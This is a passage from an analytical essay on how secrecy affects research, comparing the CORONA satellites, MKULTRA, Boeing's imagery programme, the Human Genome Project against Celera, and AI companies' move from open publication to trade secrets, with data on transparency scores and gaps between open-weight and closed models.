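The early CORONA flights failed in many different ways. In April 1959 a capsule came down near Spitsbergen in the Arctic, far from where it was meant to land. On some flights the film became brittle in the vacuum of space and broke, until Kodak changed the material. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* describes a failure in the summer of 1960, when a faulty sensor left the spacecraft in the wrong position as it separated from its booster. Soviet forces had shot down a U-2 two months earlier, so photographs were urgently needed. Lockheed suspected that the small hot-gas rockets that spun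 the capsule to keep it steady were making it tumble, and replaced them with cold-gas ones.

Discoverer XIII, launched on 10 August with the new system, returned its capsule undamaged but carried no film. Discoverer XIV followed on 18 August, and an aircraft caught its capsule the next day. The film covered about 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights combined. The programme soon helped correct what the CIA now calls wild overestimates of Soviet missile and bomber production. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The programme ran until 1972 and brought back over 800,000 photographs.

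CORONA took thirty months from approval to its first film, which is extremely fast for a kind of machine nobody had built before. Secrecy hid the satellites' purpose, but it did not let the team fail in private. The public knew the launches as Discoverer, supposedly a series of scientific satellites, and could see that they kept going wrong. The cover story lasted long enough to cause trouble with a museum label. A declassified memo from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which took over American spy satellites in 1961, shows that an officer wanted to delete the label's claim that the Discoverer XIV capsule had brought back scientific data.

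The CORONA satellite that flew fits the model less well than the project Quarles refused. No researcher ran a secret pilot and then took the results to a reluctant manager. The president knew about the programme and approved it before the first flight, and official opinion changed because of Sputnik, a Soviet satellite that everyone could hear on the radio. Joseph and Poznansky accept that the period after Sputnik is effectively a separate case.

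They still think the earlier refusal shows what would have happened if the Air Force had been the only option. It does for the months before Sputnik, but after that an open organisation might have approved the satellite too, because its expected value had risen so much. The plan for Second Story is better evidence for secrecy, since the people closest to the work thought that hiding the project would get it built. Secrecy probably also helped CORONA by keeping the number of decision-makers small, but the president's support would have protected an open programme as well.

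### Mind control

The freedom that helps a researcher test an unlikely satellite also allows much worse projects. In the early 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control minds. CIA director Allen Dulles authorised MKULTRA in April 1953 and chose the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run it. Dulles set aside $300,000 outside the normal financial controls and told the bookkeepers to pay on the signatures of Gottlieb and the head of his division.

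Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. In San Francisco, sex workers brought men to a CIA safe house, where staff secretly drugged and watched them. The programme also experimented on prisoners overseas, though many of its subjects were American citizens. Its other methods included hypnosis, isolation and sensory deprivation, according to the National Security Archive (2024), which published more than 1,200 records on the CIA's mind-control research.

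Dulles behaved much like the manager in the model. In late 1953 Frank Olson, a civilian who worked for the Army, fell to his death from a hotel window after the team drugged him without his knowledge. Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticising his judgement, but did not formally reprimand him or order an investigation of the rest of MKULTRA. One senior official had warned that a formal reprimand would discourage "initiative and enthusiasm".

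Joseph and Poznansky expect a patriotic researcher to stop when the results are bad, and in a sense Gottlieb did. He eventually concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to use in operations, and important parts of the programme ended. This took nearly ten years, a long time to continue a failed pilot. Kantrowitz would expect roughly this of a project with no outside critics.

The model also leaves out much of what was wrong with MKULTRA. It includes only the harms officials expect to suffer themselves, such as disgrace or prosecution. The suffering of the people they drugged counts only if somebody may be blamed for it. Gottlieb destroyed the files in 1973 on the orders of Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, which made blame even less likely. A project can therefore be indefensible even if it is worthwhile for everyone in the model. A Senate committee later found that the experiments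 showed "a fundamental disregard for the value of human life".

The evidence in this case also has gaps. Gottlieb never explained why he hid the worst experiments from his managers, so Joseph and Poznansky infer his reasons from the circumstances. Helms, who ranked between Gottlieb and Dulles for much of the programme, knew some of the details, but it is unclear how many.

Joseph and Poznansky predict that secret agencies will abandon a larger share of their ideas after testing and that some of the surviving ideas will be radical inventions. Checking this would require a list of secret pilot projects, including failed ones, which nobody outside the agencies has. CORONA became famous because it succeeded and MKULTRA because it caused a scandal, so they are weak evidence of how often secret research succeeds.

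### Boeing's satellites

The NRO's later record better illustrates what secrecy does after a project is approved. In September 1999 the agency chose Boeing to build its next generation of spy satellites, under a programme called Future Imagery Architecture. In its announcement, the NRO (1999) promised a more capable and less costly system, but added that "the contract cost is classified".

Lockheed, which had built nearly all the earlier spy satellites, had been the favourite. Boeing had little experience with the large optical systems used to photograph the ground. In September 2005 John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, cancelled Boeing's optical satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Satellite Shift Snubs Boeing* attributes his decision to technical problems and huge cost overruns. Lockheed Martin received a contract for another previous-generation satellite, to reduce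 the risk of a gap in coverage. Boeing kept the radar satellites, a smaller part of the programme.

The cost is known only roughly. Industry analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Pentagon May Slash Boeing Contract*) that the government had spent more than $10 billion since 1999, including about $4 billion in overruns. The Center for Public Integrity, citing officials who let the information slip, puts the cost at nearly $10 billion for a project that was supposed to cost $5 billion to $7 billion. In 2011 the NRO's director, Bruce Carlson, called the programme a "colossal failure", according to the Associated Press (*Ultrasecret satellite spy shop NRO turns 50*, 2011).

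Alden Munson, then the government's top official for buying intelligence systems, explained the failure at a conference (SpaceNews, 2008). He said Boeing had offered an unrealistically low price to break into a new business, and the government had accepted a cost estimate that was three or four times too small by various calculations. The government had also let Boeing oversee much of its own engineering, a job officials used to do.

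Despite the secrecy, the public could learn that the programme was in trouble, though not how much. An expert panel began examining it in late 2002 and reported in the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003). The panel found the programme "significantly underfunded and technically flawed" and thought that nobody could carry it out as it then stood. The report was unclassified, and press coverage that September, two years before the cancellation, included *Military Space Program in Disarray* (2003).

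The report therefore gave a clear warning to the government and anyone else who read it. But the panel also thought more money and a new schedule could save the programme, and advised continuing. When it reviewed military space programmes again in 2004, it saw some progress. Jablonski's *Report shows space programs improving*, written for the Air Force's news service, emphasised the improvement, while FlightGlobal's *Task force slams inefficient budgeting, poor decisions and lack of co-ordination* emphasised the remaining faults. In the summer of 2005 another panel recommended stopping work on the optical satellites.

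Secrecy may have delayed the warning. Outsiders could not compare Boeing's price with the work it had promised, and three years passed before the first panel looked at the programme. The panel also found that some space programme managers avoided reporting problems, or were discouraged when they tried. But it was writing about classified and unclassified programmes together, and it blamed excessive optimism rather than secrecy.

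The panel's other main example, a missile-warning satellite system called SBIRS High, suggests that openness would not have been enough. Its cost figures were public and Congress could follow its overruns, but the panel still called it a possible "case study for how not to execute a space program". It too had an optimistic bid, too little money and a contractor doing the government's job.

Joseph and Poznansky claim that secrecy helps most at the beginning, when a small team tests an idea, and that even a secret agency may do better to share information widely as the project grows. The failure of Future Imagery Architecture does not refute them, because the NRO had already approved Boeing's satellites at the highest level and committed billions of dollars to them. The failure is closer to the problem of the dishonest report, since the agency relied on a price from a company that wanted the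 contract, much as a manager in the model relies on results that only the researcher has seen.

The programme also shows that secrecy alone does not explain CORONA's speed. Both programmes were secret and used private contractors, but CORONA returned film after thirty months, while the other had no working optical satellite after six years. CORONA had a small team, and the government kept control of the work and funded it through thirteen failures.

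## The human genome, an open public project and a closed company

Unlike the spy satellite programmes, the publicly funded project to sequence the human genome was open. It released its results within a day of producing them, while a private competitor, Celera Genomics, restricted access to its own. Celera's restrictions ended at different times for different genes, which later made it possible to estimate their effect on research.

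A genome is all of an organism's DNA, a chain built from four chemical "letters", A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Genes are stretches of DNA that tell cells how to make proteins. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year, $3 billion plan to work out the order of all the letters. Six countries eventually took part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, provided 90 percent of the money for the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

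### Two ways to shred a newspaper

The sequencing method of the 1990s could read only 500 to 750 letters of DNA at a time. Both sides used shotgun sequencing, which breaks DNA into random overlapping pieces, reads each piece and has a computer join those that match. Human DNA is hard to assemble this way because it contains many repeated passages, so the computer can easily join two pieces that look alike but come from different places.

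Robert Waterston, one of the public project's leaders, compared assembling the genome to reassembling shredded Sunday newspapers, according to Genome Biology (2004). The public project first divided the genome into overlapping stretches of about 170,000 letters and worked out where each belonged. It then shredded and reassembled each stretch separately, so any mistake stayed within a small region. Celera instead shredded the whole genome at once.

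Celera's method skipped the early mapping but made it harder to assemble the sequence by computer. To make assembly easier, Celera read both ends of longer fragments whose approximate length it knew. If two pieces came from opposite ends of a 10,000-letter fragment, they had to be about 10,000 letters apart in the finished sequence.

Both methods require reading the genome several times over, because the pieces fall at random. At fivefold coverage, each letter appears in five pieces on average, but some appear in none. In an idealised calculation, the share missed is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent, which is 20 million letters of the human genome. Tenfold coverage would miss fewer than 140,000.

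Geneticists argued about the two methods in 1996 and 1997. Waterston, Lander and Sulston explain in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that making the maps and preparing the DNA accounted for less than a tenth of the cost of sequencing. The public project's scientists therefore expected to save little by shredding the whole genome at once, and feared that turning the result into a finished sequence would cost much more.

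### Online within a day

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to coordinate the sequencing of the human genome. They agreed on what became known as the Bermuda Principles, under which laboratories would put new sequence in free public databases within 24 hours. The previous American rule had allowed six months. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* adds that nobody was to get privileged early access to the data, and that participants pledged not to seek patents.

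The idea of daily release came mainly from biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Two of them, Waterston and John Sulston, had found that sharing unfinished data helped laboratories coordinate their work and catch mistakes. In the human project, the rule also addressed a fear that gene patents would obstruct research.

Some scientists worried that early release would spread poor data or let others publish the first analysis. Germany, France and Japan had policies that favoured patents or commercial use, and had to make exceptions for the project. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the rule was partly an aspiration and that laboratories applied it flexibly. The rule also depended on the power of public funders, who can evidently require openness as well as secrecy. A laboratory that ignored the rule could expect this to count against its next application for an American grant.

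### Celera enters the race

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter launched Celera, announcing that it would sequence the human genome within three years and promising to release data every three months. Scientists on the public project objected that this broke the Bermuda rule. Venter replied that Celera was a company and did not have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Celera later dropped the quarterly releases.

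| Date | Public project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starts, aiming to finish by 2005 | |
| February 1996 | Agrees to daily release | |
| 1998 | Moves its target to 2003 and later adds an early rough draft | Forms in May |
| 1999 | Begins large-scale sequencing in the middle of the year | Begins sequencing human DNA on 8 September |
| June 2000 | Announces a rough draft on the 26th | Finishes sequencing on the 17th and announces its first assembly on the 26th |
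| February 2001 | Publishes its draft | Publishes its draft and stops sequencing |
| April 2003 | Declares the sequence complete | |

The public project responded to Celera by asking for more money and bringing its finishing date forward by two years. It had been aiming for a nearly perfect sequence, but decided to release a rough draft first so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. Many observers at the time credited Celera with the change.

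The obvious estimate of the time saved is two years, but the true figure could be higher or lower. In early 1998, less than 5 percent of the genome had been sequenced, and Venter, Adams and colleagues write in *The Sequence of the Human Genome* that the goal of finishing by 2005 looked uncertain. If they were right, the public project might have finished after 2005 without a rival. But they had an interest in making the public project look slow. The equipment maker behind Celera also introduced a much faster sequencing machine in 1998, and better machines would probably have sped up the public work even without a race.

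The public project began large-scale human sequencing only a few months before Celera did, and both had a draft about a year later. Comparing the public project's thirteen years with Celera's nine months of sequencing is misleading because the thirteen years include other work. The public project spent much of the 1990s making maps and working on simpler organisms. After the draft, it spent almost three more years producing a much more complete sequence, which Celera did not attempt.

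### How much Celera borrowed

Celera had planned tenfold coverage over three years. It reduced this to about fivefold, partly because a trial on the fruit fly had shown that less than tenfold was enough and partly because it could download the public project's data. It split the public sequences into 550-letter pieces and added them to its own, which raised total coverage to about eightfold. Venter and colleagues say they used the public data to speed up the work. The public project could not do the same with Celera's data, because Celera did not release it until 2001 and then forbade redistribution.

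The two sides disagreed about how much the public data helped Celera. Waterston and colleagues objected that Celera had cut the data into evenly spaced pieces, each overlapping the next by half its length, so a computer could simply put them back together. They tested this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. With evenly spaced pieces at twofold coverage, half of the reassembled sequence was in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random pieces, the figure was only 11,000, even at fivefold coverage. They concluded that Celera had not produced an independent sequence. Celera had also used the public project's maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes.

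Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that the test was unrealistic. Most of the public data consisted of short, unordered fragments with errors, and chromosome 22 is only about 1 percent of the genome. When they repeated the test with all the public data and allowed for errors, the figure for chromosome 22 fell to about 20,000 letters. They said Celera's own 27 million paired readings had determined the order of the assembly, but conceded that the assembly was not a completely "pure" use of Celera's method.

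Both groups were defending their own work, and each chose test conditions that suited its case. Holding's *Refining the genome* reports a later comparison in which the method did very well on about 95 percent of the gene-rich part of the genome but failed on long passages that were nearly identical to each other. But Celera's 2001 paper did not include an assembly made from its own data alone, so we can't tell from the company's timetable how fast a closed company would have been without an open rival's data.

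### Genes under licence

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, final version 2013), Williams examined what happened to the genes that Celera sequenced first. From 2001 anyone could view Celera's sequence on its website or order it on a free DVD, after agreeing not to pass it on or use it commercially. Academics could use it in non-commercial research and publish their results. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product from the data had to negotiate a licence.

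These restrictions were much milder than classification, and everyone knew they would be short-lived. The public project was going to sequence all of Celera's genes by 2003, which would put them in the public domain. Venter said the drug companies knew this when they signed up, but "didn't want to wait for it".

Williams identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, about 6 percent of all known human genes. She compared them with 2,851 genes sequenced in the same year that were already public. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers and the known links to diseases or other traits, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

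| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated effect of Celera's restrictions (standard error) | Effect as a share of the average for all genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | −0.33 (0.10) | −15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | −15.8 points (1.5) | −35% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | −1.7 points (0.6) | −21% |
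| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | −1.4 points (0.5) | −23% |

The effects in the table are smaller than the raw differences because they are adjusted for how many papers each gene had attracted before 2001. The adjustment is needed because some public laboratories had targeted genes of known medical importance first, such as the one for Huntington's disease, and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams summarises the loss as roughly 20 to 30 percent, although the estimates for individual outcomes span a wider range.

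A count of earlier papers may not capture everything that makes a gene promising, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. The number of new papers on a Celera gene rose in the first year after the gene entered the public domain and stayed higher until the data ended in 2009. If scientists had only been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, the number should have risen briefly and then dropped.

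Her third test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but the 2003 genes, which had stayed under restriction for an extra year, continued to have fewer known links to traits. The results are consistent with a permanent lag of one year, although the gap was statistically significant in only some years.

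### Why free access was not enough

Research suffered even though academics could use Celera's data free of charge. Williams suggests that the terms may have put people off. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to develop products and may have wanted to avoid negotiating a licence. A company with an idea for a diagnostic test would have had to describe it to Celera, which was developing gene-based products of its own and might have copied it.

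Gene patents are a useful comparison because researchers could also need a licence to use a patented gene, but the patent office made applicants disclose the full DNA sequence. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important difference in later research or product development. The estimates generally rule out an effect of more than 5 to 15 percent in either direction. Sampat and Williams think this is probably because the sequences in both groups were in the open databases that researchers normally used, while Celera's ban on redistribution kept its data out of them.

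This suggests that poor access to the information did more harm than private ownership of it. That would help separate these two effects in the wartime patent evidence, where secrecy orders both hid inventions and suspended their owners' rights. But courts had ruled on very few gene patents, so it is unclear how many later products needed a licence. If the patents were narrow, they would have had little effect even without disclosure.

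### What the comparison leaves out

Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on other genes instead. Surveys of biomedical researchers suggest that restricted access affects which projects they choose. If scientists did switch to other genes, the loss to research as a whole was smaller than the loss on Celera's genes, though they may still have moved to less useful projects.

Williams also takes Celera's entry as given and compares what happened with a world in which Celera sequenced the same genes and put them in the public domain at once. Without Celera, many of those genes might not have been available to anyone in 2001, even under a licence. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, she could not measure how much Celera helped by making data available earlier. If competition brought the whole genome forward by a year or two, that gain could easily outweigh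 the loss on 6 percent of genes.

So competition probably got the sequence finished sooner, while restricted access slowed the research that followed. Williams suggests that a government could have kept the benefit of competition and avoided the slowdown by paying Celera a lump sum to put its data in the public domain. The restrictions did limited damage because the public project replaced Celera's data within two years, whereas AI companies' trade secrets have no set time limit.

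## Commercial AI companies, from open publication to trade secrets

Unlike Celera, the leading AI companies spent years publishing much of their best research and became secretive only as it grew commercially valuable. Comparing the two periods gives a rough test of whether secrecy slows commercial research, although spending, computing power and training methods changed at the same time. The term "open commercial development" therefore describes the industry of 2017 much better than that of 2026.

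### From the transformer to GPT-4

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and nearly every other large language model. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most earlier models processed tokens one after another. For each token, a transformer calculates how relevant the other tokens are and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. During training it can do this for all the tokens at once, which suits chips that run many calculations in parallel.

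"Attention Is All You Need" gave the equations, the number and size of the layers, the training settings and the hardware. Training the larger version of the model took eight graphics processors three and a half days. Anyone with similar equipment and some skill could rebuild it. OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, used the design in its first GPT model a year later.

Publishing also helped companies hire. For a decade they had attracted academics with high pay and a promise to let them keep publishing, as Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*. The Atomic Energy Commission could not make scientists that promise in 1949, and it had trouble filling its posts.

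After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, language models became a business. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gave many test results and described the company's safety work, but left out the model's size, the hardware, the training data, the training method and the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders have had to estimate the missing figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation.

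By early 2024 the top companies were asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic published its safety research but held back findings on how to make models more capable. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to explain their most advanced models.

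The limits later tightened. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Albergotti had called Meta the only exception, because it published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. In April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights.

### Scores for transparency

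Every year since 2023, researchers have scored AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether they disclose the compute they used. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models and the models' effect on the economy.

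Part of the fall comes from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the 2025 edition made several indicators harder to satisfy. It also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. But companies already in the index also lost points. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

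The index is only a loose guide to research secrecy, because companies earn points for explaining their usage policies as well as for disclosing technical details that a rival could use. The average score rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024, while the leading companies were publishing less. Much of that rise came from information that companies released specifically for the index.

The scores also show that developers can release a model without explaining how to make it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30 points. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but IBM does not compete at the frontier, where rivals would gain most from the details.

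### Models that stay inside

Companies also keep some of their most capable models out of public view. Staff typically test and refine a new model for months before its release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's leading mathematics competition in summer 2025, months before its planned release.

One reason to delay releasing a model is to test it. Another is that a model that can write code and help with research may be worth more to its owner as a tool than as a product, since selling it would give competitors the same help. Google's engineers have their own version of Gemini, which the company trained on its private data.

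Governments may give companies another reason to keep their work secret. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the US Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models and that Anthropic had responded by shutting off access for everyone. It suggested that other companies might now be wary of showing off their best work.

No public record shows how long AI companies usually take to announce a capability after they first have it. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* puts the delay at three to nine months, but this is a guess.

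In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's research. According to Globaia, which summarised METR's report of 5 November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Its estimate was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The assessment was also meant to cover how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic cancelled that part before METR reached a conclusion. Trends based on public models may therefore understate recent progress, and even an outside assessor invited by the company may be unable to determine by how much.

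### Faster progress with less publication

If secrecy greatly slowed AI research, progress at the frontier might have slowed after 2023. One way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

A similar index that Epoch built for mathematics shows how results from different tests can go on one scale. It assumes that the chance of a model answering a question correctly is

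1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, and a model two units better has an 88 percent chance. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the answers, so it can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests.

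Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, slightly above that trend.

Progress looks slow in the first year after the GPT-4 report. GPT-4 scored about 126.2, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that its rivals needed a year to catch up, though secrecy could have made that take longer. The scores are also imprecise, and GPT-4's true value could be anywhere from about 121 to 130.

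Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

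The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. The fourth tested models on unusual machine-learning problems, allowing only five attempts and no outside tools, and showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the acceleration may be narrower than the ECI suggests.

None of this shows that secrecy is harmless, because other things changed at about the time publication shrank. Companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, let models use more compute for each answer, and made training runs larger. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 24 times its estimate for GPT-4, though Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. The Manhattan Project also sped up as it became more secret, because its budget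 grew enormously.

A fair test of secrecy's effect would need a comparison industry with the same money and chips whose companies had kept publishing, and none exists. If that industry would have gained 18 points a year, secrecy would be reducing the annual gain by four points, and the chart would still show the same acceleration. Faster progress could also be causing the secrecy, since it makes each result more valuable and gives companies more reason to hide it.

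The damage may also take longer to appear. Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer of the AI start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that the most successful AI companies were building on work from Google and universities. They could keep using that work after they had stopped publishing much themselves. In 1945 the Tolman committee expected the harm from secrecy to show after about twenty years, and the leading AI companies have been this closed for only about three.

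### How methods get out

The companies' secrets are also less secure than a classified project's. Researchers change jobs, and California, where many of the companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor. All eight of the transformer's inventors had left Google by 2023. Trade-secret law forbids researchers from taking documents or revealing confidential methods, but they cannot easily forget which experiments failed. An engineer who learned the same things on a classified project would still be bound by secrecy after leaving.

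Researchers still publish some methods, especially at universities and at companies that hope to attract developers to their models. An open-weight release reveals more than a paper, because other people can inspect the model's design and train it for new purposes. Companies also lose secrets to hackers. In 2023 one broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

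Once a company sells a model with a new ability, its competitors know that the ability is possible and can test the product to see where it succeeds. They can also use a technique called distillation, in which they send the stronger model, or teacher, many questions and train their own weaker model, or student, to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers independently.

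In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges, according to Axios. The accusation comes from a competitor and does not show how much the companies gained. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation helps most with the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the frontier. It also credits part of the Chinese laboratories' success to their own researchers, compute and training methods.

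When a company sells access to a language model, rivals can query it and train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. This gives the company a reason to keep its best model unreleased. Bell Telephone Laboratories, by contrast, could sell transistors and still know more than its customers about how to make them.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. The company said it had used reinforcement learning and showed that the model improved with more training and more time to think. But it did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

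On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper that described its training. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem several times and received a reward for each attempt, based mainly on whether the answer was correct. Training then made the better attempts more likely.

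The method scores each attempt by subtracting its group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If one attempt out of four is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An experimental version that learned to reason only through this method improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on an American mathematics competition.

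*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* puts the delay between o1-preview and R1 at four months, compared with more than a year between GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4. Epoch's scores suggest that the length of R1's delay depends on which model it is compared with.

| Model | Weights | Release | ECI score (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Closed | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 (132.2–139.3) |
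| o1 | Closed | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | Open | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) |

R1 came out four months after o1-preview and beat it, but scored lower than the full o1. R1's May update came close to o1, and in July, seven months after o1's release, Alibaba's Qwen3 became the first open-weight model in Epoch's data to beat it. Test scores are also an incomplete measure of the gap between open and closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 could do many of the same jobs as the leading closed ones.

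It is unclear how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, so it had probably started work before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek could not have copied the reasoning that OpenAI hid, but it could have used the visible answers. Most likely, DeepSeek combined its own parallel work with clues from OpenAI's product.

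The secret did not last long compared with earlier ones in cryptography. GCHQ was more than three years ahead of open researchers with the encryption method now called RSA, and IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis sixteen years before outsiders published it. Far more people were working on language models in 2024 than on ciphers in 1974, and they could try out the product whose workings were secret.

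### Four months behind, or seven

Researchers have since measured the delay more systematically by checking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open-weight ones. The general figures in the table come from Epoch AI's earlier estimate and its May 2026 update. The recent results on single skills come from its *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its figures in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

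| Source and date | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, October 2025 | General capability (ECI) | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch, May 2026 | General capability (ECI), since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking skills of models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
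| Epoch, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

There is no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed, while Epoch, using different tests, found a slightly wider gap in general capability. The four-month figure is also only approximate. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months to close. The two calculations can give different results because closed models tend to improve in jumps.

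AISI's range also doesn't show some of the variation between tasks and models. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than another seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier in hacking. AISI warns that these results apply only to hacking.

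Other testers also find a substantial gap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost half. But testers may also overstate the gap, because they often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly run copy may perform worse than the original.

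Secrecy is only one possible cause of the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so it would probably still lead them if it published everything. MiniMax and Zhipu stay within months of the frontier with much less compute, which suggests that the important methods spread quickly.

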